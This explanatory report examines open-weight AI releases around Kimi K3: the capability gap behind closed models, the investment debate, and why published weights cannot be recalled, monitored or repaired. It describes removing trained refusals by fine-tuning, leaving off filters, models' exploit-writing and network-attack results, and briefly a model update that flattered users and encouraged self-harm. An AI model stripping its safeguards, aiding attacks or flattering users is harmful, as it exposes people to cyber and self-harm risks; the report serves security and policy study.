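# Open-weight releases of near-frontier AI models: why they are hard to control and whether they slow investment in computing power

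## What an open-weight release is, and the dispute over Kimi K3

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model outputs. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run it and modify it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights of their best models on private servers and sell access. Since early 2025, a series of open-weight models, most of them Chinese, has trailed the best closed models by only months. The release of one of them, Kimi K3, in July 2026 started a public argument about whether anyone can control a model once its weights are out, and whether free models discourage companies from spending on the data centres and chips that run AI.

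### Weights, access and computing power

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm runs text and other data through the model and adjusts these billions or trillions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* likens them to dials. Their final values hold most of what the model has learned, so anyone who copies the file containing them also copies the model's abilities. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the size of K3's file as 1.56 terabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary external drive. Running K3 is much harder than storing it, because its 2.8 trillion parameters are too many for a single Nvidia DGX B200, a server with eight data-centre chips, according to figures in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek,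 China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

Most people use closed models, which stay on machines the developer controls. When someone types a question into the ChatGPT app, it goes to OpenAI's machines, which send back an answer. An open-weight model can run on the user's own device. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. K3 is too large for a phone, and most users access models of its size through a hosting provider, a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines and sells access. A programmer who pays for K3 this way sends requests over the internet much as a ChatGPT user does, but can switch to another provider of the same model the next day or, with enough money, run it on their own machines.

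"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open-source", although people often use them interchangeably. In *Open Language Models*, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, so that outsiders can study how the developer built the model and repeat the work. A Swiss public consortium has released a national model this way, according to Mozilla, but few other developers do. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none supplied the required information about training data. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

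Open weights also come with licences, which vary. DeepSeek and Zhipu have released models under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, attached conditions to K3. According to Lambert, a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million. Courts have tested few of these terms.

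Training compute is the computing power used to produce a model's weights, and inference compute is the computing power used for each answer the model gives afterwards. The two often come from different owners. Moonshot had enough training compute to build K3 but too little inference compute to serve it, and within days of the launch it stopped accepting new subscribers. Publishing the weights is one way round such a shortage, since hosting providers then run the model on machines they have already paid for. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, described this to Scientific American as unlocking capacity "that other people have invested in". The distinction matters for the argument about spending because a data centre counts as capital expenditure (capex) whether it trains new models or serves old ones.

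### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3 and after

Meta made open-weight language models popular with Llama in 2023. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 brought them to the attention of investors and governments. R1 was a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it arrived soon after American companies had introduced the technique. Stock market investors briefly took R1 as a sign that AI would need fewer chips than planned.

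OpenAI followed in August 2025 with gpt-oss, under a permissive licence. It differed from R1 because OpenAI, like Google, publishes some models but keeps its most capable ones behind its own service, while Chinese developers were mostly publishing their best. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi counted ten occasions between R1 and K3 when observers could have declared that China had caught up, and judged that none had fundamentally changed the situation. Most of them involved DeepSeek or Kimi models. The last on the list was GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026.

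Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (Beijing government, *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, 2026). The company's announcement, *Kimi K3*, acknowledged that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the leading closed models. At first customers could use K3 only through Moonshot's service. The weights became available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, on 27 July (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026). Much of the argument about K3 as an open-weight model therefore took place when Moonshot had promised the weights but not yet released them.

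K3 lost its position in September, when the phone and car maker Xiaomi took first place among open-weight models with MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Franzen (2026) reports this in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, citing the ranking kept by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot responded with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released its weights on 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from bulk data. Amazon then released the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December, citing demand from customers who wanted to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data (Amazon, 2026).

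Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) rated Kimi K3.1 Pro the strongest open-weight model overall and Ergo the strongest from the United States as of 3 December 2026. On the same day, DeepSeek published a policy of approving the release of weights separately from the launch of an online service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that a model approved for the service will not automatically qualify for download. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights.

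### Dean Ball's post

Investors were already nervous before K3 was announced. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) found that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that depended on customers continuing to pay a premium for the best models. According to thezvi, Alphabet's shares fell 4.4% and Nvidia's more than 2% on the day of the announcement.

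On 17 July Dean Ball posted observations about K3 on X. Ball had been an adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and was reportedly the main drafter of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. According to Building Our Future's *Build an American Third-Path for AI*, he had joined OpenAI that month to lead a team that works on legislation, catastrophic risks and the company's dealings with government.

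In the post, Ball called K3 very good, thought copying from American models could not explain its performance, and placed it level with the best public models of early 2026. He was surprised that the Chinese state allowed the release of such a capable model, though he said he might accept the risk himself. He expected the Trump administration to discourage the use of Chinese models through official warnings rather than a ban. He also thought a world dominated by open weights might end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as a public service. He wrote that models as capable as K3 made the world slightly more dangerous, but not enough for most people to notice yet.

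The two claims that drew lasting attention come from the same paragraph. One is that open-weight models are "effectively ungovernable". Ball mentioned this without arguing for it, while trying to explain why "accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster and generally oppose regulating it, were so pleased with K3. He suspected they liked the protection that ungovernable models gave to AI as a whole, and he compared them to the hill peoples in James Scott's history of communities that evaded the state.

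The strength of the claim depends on what "govern" means. It could mean only that a developer loses control of a model after publishing it, which hardly anyone disputes. Microsoft (2026), in a letter defending open weights, accepted that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The claim could also mean that no law can affect how anyone uses the model, but Ball's own post counts against that reading, since he expected a few agency bulletins to be enough to scare regulated companies away from Chinese models. The version worth testing lies somewhere between these two.

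The post's other claim is that "open-weight models deter further AI capex", which it also states without explaining why. Lambert supplied the reasoning a few days later in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, arguing that strong free models cut closed developers' margins, which leaves those developers less profit to reinvest and makes investors less willing to fund the next round. Lambert thought Ball was right about this.

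### What "decelerationist" meant

Ball summed up the investment claim by calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow the improvement of the most capable models. But open-weight models plausibly speed up diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, because a free model lowers the price of AI and lets more businesses use and adapt it. cloudmagazin (2026) drew the same distinction in its summary of the post. Many readers missed it, as thezvi remarked, and thought Ball meant that open-weight models slow AI down in general.

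Separating the two speeds resolves some of the disagreement. Lambert, who builds open models and argues for them, accepted that they slow the frontier and welcomed it, because slower progress gives society more time to deal with new capabilities while cheaper models spread the benefits. The effect on the frontier is still disputed. thezvi pointed out that open releases also let developers build on each other's work, and believed this had sped up progress in the past. He thought the loss of financial reward would probably outweigh that effect if governments made openness compulsory at the frontier, a much more extreme situation than the present one.

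Ball's paragraph also conflates progress at the frontier with capital spending, a problem his defenders have tended to overlook. If many customers moved to free models, closed developers might train fewer giant models while hosting providers bought more chips to meet demand. Progress at the frontier would then slow, but total spending could still rise. Evidence about one may therefore not apply to the other.

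### The reaction, and the question of motive

The response was fierce, and much of it was about things Ball had not said. The investor Will Manidis read the post as a call to push a cheaper competitor out of the American market, but Ball had only predicted government pressure on Chinese models, not asked for it. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot" during a related exchange about which agencies had restricted Chinese AI. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science advisers, had already warned of "companies seeking regulatory capture" in a statement about AI policy to Axios, which published it on the day of Ball's post in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

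Other critics disputed the economic argument. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Kristian Stout (2026) replied that a cheap substitute does not necessarily end investment. He also argued that Ball could not consistently claim both that the frontier stays valuable and that open weights will remove the money needed to reach it.

The most persistent complaint was about Ball's employer. OpenAI depends on selling access to closed models, and Moonshot and DeepSeek are putting pressure on its prices, so The Decoder called criticism of open weights from an OpenAI strategist "not without self-interest". That is a fair reason to check the argument but a weaker reason to reject it, partly because the other side has interests too. Nvidia, for instance, publishes open models in the hope of selling more chips, and Yoav Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest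 had taken over the debate on all sides. OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares, and it may not benefit when its own strategist says that free competitors will frighten off investors.

Ball replied that he had held these views before OpenAI hired him. He pointed to essays he wrote in 2024 that urged the United States to lead in open-source AI and also warned that frontier models might one day become too dangerous to publish. He said he stood by both positions and thought that day was getting closer. He added that the amount of hostility had made it pointless for him to keep testing ideas on X.

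The 2024 passages support part of the reply. They show that Ball did not oppose open models and was already worried about danger, but they aren't evidence about capex. An essay he published in June 2026, weeks before he took the OpenAI job, is better evidence on that point. In the passage that Willison (2026) quoted on 26 June, Ball argued that AI companies recover their costs in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. He was criticizing government delay of new models, and he blamed competition in general rather than open weights in particular, but the passage contains the core of the investment argument.

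Ball put the two claims in the same paragraph, but neither depends on the other, so each needs its own evidence. Even if nobody could ever recall or police published weights, spending on computing power might still rise, because every copy needs chips to run on and cheap models could attract users who would never have paid for closed ones. And if governments learned to license every host and trace every copy of K3, the licensed hosts could still undercut OpenAI and Anthropic, and investors might still hold back.

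## How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

The capability gap is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, and it matters to both of Ball's claims. For people worried about danger, the gap is time to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar models without the safeguards. For investors, the gap is roughly how long a closed developer can charge for a capability before someone else gives it away. A two-year gap would weaken both claims considerably.

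Estimates for models released in 2026 run from about two months to about eight. Most of that spread comes from how people measure.

### Matching dates on a combined index

Testers estimate the gap in months indirectly. They score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and combine each model's scores into one number. They then find the date when a closed model first scored as well as the best open model does now.

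Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled data and counted the two models as level if the open one scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The gap averaged four months.

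Winning 5% of the time is a lenient standard. When Epoch AI required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the gap grew to six months. A rougher calculation from the same data gives nearly seven months. The average difference in score was 8 points, and Epoch found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Four months is therefore the low end of what Epoch's data support.

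The lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka measures it on the day a developer publishes the weights, using an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. K3 was 95 days behind on that day, counting back to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April. DeepSeek R1 had been 130 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no open model had overtaken it in the 29 days since. The lag is at its lowest when a new leading open model is released, then grows until another overtakes it. Epoch's daily average includes the time between releases, which is one reason it is higher.

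The choice of benchmarks can matter even more. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best closed models. It used a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI calculated the abilities that best fitted the results across five subject areas, and V4 Pro's matched that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before.

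DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them used tasks that developers could not easily have trained on. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics competitions, where both models scored above 90%. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

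### Cyber tasks and long tasks

AISI measured cyber ability separately, using 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert, and models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when AISI ran the tests, did about as well at every level as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

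AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released. From both kinds of test, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025.

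A larger gap on long tasks makes sense, since an attack stops at the first step the model cannot manage. But AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and a run could stall either because the model lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. Mozilla found a smaller gap on long tasks using data from METR, which measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete half the time. Mozilla estimates that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The gap is therefore probably not larger on every kind of long task, but it may well be larger for long cyberattacks.

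The gap is also wide in at least one specialised area besides cyber. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test in which models use photos of half-built IKEA furniture to reason about its assembly. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on this test, where the top score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.

### Kimi K3's results

K3 looked very strong in its first days. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on rankings by the evaluator Arena, where K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a web page. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed K3 third on its Intelligence Index, behind the same two models and comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published itself, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in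 *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

thezvi reported a less favorable result, a preliminary and unofficial ECI reading that put K3 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic but ahead of Google, Meta and SpaceX. K3 also fell exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, so it only matched the existing pace of improvement. K3 can be in third place and still trail by six months because a ranking doesn't measure the size of the gap.

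The six-month figure is imprecise, however. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 came out between 5 February and 16 April, and Epoch AI scored all five between 155 and 157, with an uncertainty range of about ten points on each. A score in that range cannot distinguish a three-month lag from a five-month one. thezvi estimated a lag of at least four months, most likely six. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom thezvi cites, judged that the quality of K3's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was about eight months behind.

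K3 did much worse on cyber tasks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on ExploitBench before Moonshot published the weights. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the model has to turn each one into a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, but the leading models reached it for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

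On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes called the results preliminary because they could run only a few tests on K3. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

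### Reasons to think the real gap is larger

Many benchmarks are now close to saturated, meaning the best models solve nearly every task, so a model several months behind can score almost the same as the leader. In comments collected by thezvi, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, complained that people were judging K3 on "fairly saturated benchmarks" and had not tried it on very hard problems. Ball made a similar point about public benchmarks in general.

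Developers can also tune their models, deliberately or not, to the kinds of tasks in public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones. Open models were about 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Epoch says its estimate of four months may be too low for the same reason. K3 is a partial exception. Artificial Analysis ranked it second on AA-Briefcase, an office-work test, with 1543 points to Fable 5's 1574. The test's data is entirely private, so training for the test can't easily explain K3's score.

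K3 took nearly an hour per task on average to reach that score, and it cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Moonshot also ran all its published benchmarks at the maximum effort setting, at which a model writes far more intermediate reasoning before answering. thezvi noted that K3 typically used many more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests. A gap measured in months leaves out these differences in speed and cost, which can be large even between models with the same score.

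The comparison may leave out the best closed models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave it only to selected users, and K3 was still clearly behind it in July. Raschka also cautions that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Public release dates are the right ones for the investment claim, because a developer starts earning from its lead when customers can buy the model. For security, preparation can start earlier, when trusted defenders get access.

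Some errors overstate the gap. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker who spends weeks adapting a model to one purpose might get more out of it than AISI did. This probably doesn't cancel out the other problems, but it is a reason not to add several months to every published figure.

### How followers catch up

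Chinese developers have kept within months of the frontier with far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which examines whether copying can make up the difference.

One way to copy a stronger model is distillation, in which a developer sends it a very large number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Smaller distilled models retain less of the original's ability. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

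Epoch tentatively concluded that distillation makes training several times more efficient, which narrows a tenfold disadvantage but doesn't remove it. The disadvantage remains partly because a follower still needs its own computing power for reinforcement learning, in which models learn to reason well by trying many solutions and training strengthens whatever worked.

Followers also learn from published research and from knowing that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But Epoch pointed out that even a follower who understood a new method on the day it appeared would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would keep advancing in that time. This may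 partly explain why the lag is seldom shorter than two or three months. K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days is less surprising given that Moonshot was doing more post-training on a model it already had. Closed developers also learn from open ones, since they can read their papers and study their weights.

Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude. thezvi thought distillation was clearly part of how Moonshot made K3, probably with Fable 5 as the main source, but far from the whole explanation. The dates support him, because Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, only about five weeks before the K3 announcement, and K3's training data reportedly ends in early 2026. Fable's answers could therefore have influenced only the late stages of training, which fits thezvi's view that K3 is further behind in pretraining than in post-training.

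Size probably explains much of the rest. K3 has nearly twice as many parameters as DeepSeek V4, the previous very large open model, and thezvi found that it performs in practice about as well as one would expect of a Kimi model that large. Moonshot also says that design changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* similarly attributes Zhipu's results first of all to the company's great skill, developed over years of building the same line of models.

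K3's weakness at cyber tasks might result from distillation. Fable 5 refuses many cyber requests, so a model trained on its answers would see few examples of hacking. The commenter who suggested this to thezvi's readers thought it more likely that open models reason less well. The developer could also have deliberately left cyber material out of the training data.

### Is the gap shrinking?

In June 2026 the AI company Doubleword drew a straight line through two years of gaps between open-weight and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. When extended, the line reached zero on the date in the post's title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026). On 3 December, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind. He used a different Artificial Analysis index, so this is not an exact test of the forecast, but the gap had plainly not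 closed.

Evaluations of models released from April to December 2026 give a mixed picture:

| Open-weight model | What the test covered | Lag behind closed models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subject areas, some private tests | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months | CAISI (2026) |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | General index, at release | 95 days | Raschka |
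| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index, at release | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General index, at release | 175 days | Raschka |

The general results suggest some narrowing during the year. According to Mozilla, the gap on Epoch's index was also down to five points on 1 September, from an average of eight between January and May. But Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was only 71 days behind on Raschka's measure. K3.1 Pro barely improved on that, so over two years the gap has fluctuated more than it has narrowed.

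The gap on cyber shows less sign of narrowing. Barry's October estimate for Epoch is at the upper end of AISI's range from July, although the two used different tests. The gap can look smaller when a test measures one particular ability. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

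Another weakness of long-run comparisons is that followers appear to catch up as a test gets easier for everyone, because the leaders run out of room to show their advantage. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring every generation of models with the same benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the models of a particular era.

Measuring the gap in months may also be misleading, because a steady four-month lag means a growing difference in ability if the leaders are speeding up. thezvi made this point in July, writing that K3 was fewer months behind than its predecessors "but the months are denser now". Results on cyber tasks offer some support for his point. AISI counted the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest it had seen since it began testing. It also cautioned that its figure of 4 to 7 months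 does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar advances.

Epoch said in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because American export controls limit China's access to chips while American companies are building enormous data centres. Closed developers can also use their best models to speed up their own research, and can keep their strongest models private so that followers have less to copy. According to Mozilla's figures, however, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though Doubleword's forecast is a reason to distrust such extrapolation.

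In 2027, the gap will most likely keep moving between about two and seven months, depending on the test and on who has just released a model. It could grow much wider if companies stopped releasing their best models' weights, even if they remained just as good at building models. Few companies publish models this strong, and DeepSeek now decides for each new model whether to release the weights. If DeepSeek and Moonshot kept their best models private, the leading open-weight model might be something like Amazon's Ergo, which was already about six months behind when it came out.

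## Why published weights cannot be recalled, monitored or repaired

The developer of a closed model has several chances to stop a dangerous use of it. Suppose a customer asks for help breaking into a hospital's network. The developer may already have checked who the customer is. A filter, often a separate AI model, can block the request. If the request gets through, the model may refuse, as the developer trained it to do. If the model answers anyway, another filter checks the answer before the customer sees it. The developer can also keep logs, so staff who later notice a suspicious pattern can close the account. If many customers are getting past the safeguards, the developer can change the model or stop offering it.

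Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines meets only one of these obstacles, the model's trained refusal. It is part of the weights, but the user can alter the weights or download a copy that somebody else has altered. The filters are separate programs that aren't in the weights file. Nobody outside sees the request or the answer, there is no account to close, and later changes to the developer's own version don't affect the user's copy.

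Most people who use a model as large as Kimi K3 reach it through a hosting provider. The provider can choose to apply most of the controls of a closed service, but a customer it turns away can try another provider.

| Control | Closed service | Open-weight model at a hosting provider | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Developer decides | Host decides | None |
| Input and output filters | Developer runs them | Only if the host runs them | Only if the user runs them |
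| Trained refusal | Present, and customers cannot edit the weights | Present, unless the host serves an altered version | Present until someone trains it away |
| Logs | Developer can keep them | Host can keep them | Only the user has them |
| Suspension | Developer closes the account | Host closes the account, but other hosts remain | Impossible |
| Fixes | Reach every customer at once | Arrive when the host installs them | Arrive if the user installs them |
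| Withdrawal | Developer stops the service | One host can stop, others may continue | Impossible |

Companies that publish weights mostly accept that they cannot recall, monitor or repair them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) names safety training as the only protection that still applies after release. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, which makes the GLM models.

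### Recall and repair

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released that August, because downloaded copies keep working without its permission. When *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases, people were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss more than 3 million times a month.

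A developer can still delete the official file and ask hosting providers to remove the model. Casper and colleagues accept that this can make a model much harder to get. But it would inconvenience casual users most, because anyone who badly wanted the model for a harmful purpose would probably have saved a copy. A developer who keeps a model closed can still publish it later, but cannot undo the decision after publishing.

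A fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who install the new version, and flaws in a popular model persist in the products that other companies have built on it. Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro in November did not change the copies of K3 already in use. Ordinary open-source software has this problem too, but its users generally want security updates because the flaws put them at risk. The people most likely to misuse an AI model, however, have a strong reason to keep an old version with weaker safeguards.

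For legitimate users, permanence is often an advantage. A business that builds a product on a downloaded model doesn't have to worry that the developer will change or withdraw the model. Users can also repair their own copies without waiting for the developer, and outside researchers can look for flaws in ways that a closed service doesn't allow. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible.

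### Filters and refusals

Developers can publish a filter along with the weights, as Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have done. An honest business may well use it to keep its customer service assistant from explaining how to make explosives, but anyone else can leave it off. For *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, where Moonshot's filter was active, and then ran the official weights on another company's machines with no such filter.

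Trained refusals are only slightly harder to remove than filters. A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining and learns to refuse afterwards. Refusal training mostly leaves that knowledge in place, so a modest amount of further training, called fine-tuning, can make the model use it again. Fine-tuning is measured in steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly using a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues found that even the best safety training methods had repeatedly failed within dozens of steps. They estimated that even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

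Those prices come from research on models far smaller than K3. Fine-tuning the largest models takes expensive hardware and expertise, which is why Tse and colleagues think the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But once one group has done the work, it can publish the altered model for everyone else. There are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model on its own harmless data.

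An attacker might not need to remove K3's safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI found that they did not stop the model from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The institutes published this finding on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

### Unseen use and untraceable copies

Much of what the public knows about the misuse of AI comes from companies that can see how people use their models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), for example, cites AI companies' security analyses as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Nobody has comparable records for downloaded copies, so a low number of reported incidents is weaker evidence of safety for open-weight models than for closed ones.

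Tse and colleagues suggest that developers can instead study how people abuse similar closed models, examine altered versions that people post publicly, and share warnings with other companies. They concede that these substitutes do not close the gap. Closing it would be hard without giving up one of the main attractions of open weights, which is that a hospital or bank can use a model without sending confidential records to anyone.

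It can also be difficult to tell where a model came from. The police might find a model that criminals have used for fraud, or Moonshot might suspect a large hosting company of selling K3 under another name to avoid the licence fee. Comparing two sets of weights can show whether they are related. This takes little computing power for a single pair, but checking every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Existing methods also work poorly on models that combine the weights of several parents, and on distilled models, which do not copy the original's weights. In Moonshot's case, the hosting company would also have to hand over its weights, though researchers have begun to develop tests that need only the model's answers.

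Developers can hide an identifying watermark in the weights or in the text that the model writes. Marks in the text can disappear after routine changes to the model, such as compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Marks in the weights are sturdier but can still fail against distillation or a determined attempt to remove them. Tse and colleagues nevertheless think such marks are worth having, because removing them takes effort and some people who misuse a model won't bother.

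### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Since users can undo safeguards added after pretraining, some researchers have tried to stop models from learning dangerous material at all. The best-known attempt is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The filters discarded about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and used less than 1% of the computing power that training required.

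The team tested the models with harmless questions on weapons-related biology. On the harder version of the test, which did not let the models compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Filtering resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

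When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the results, Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, said that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim now looks too strong. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning would take about ten hours on a single H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and cost roughly $50. Several of these researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which also took part in *Deep Ignorance*. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

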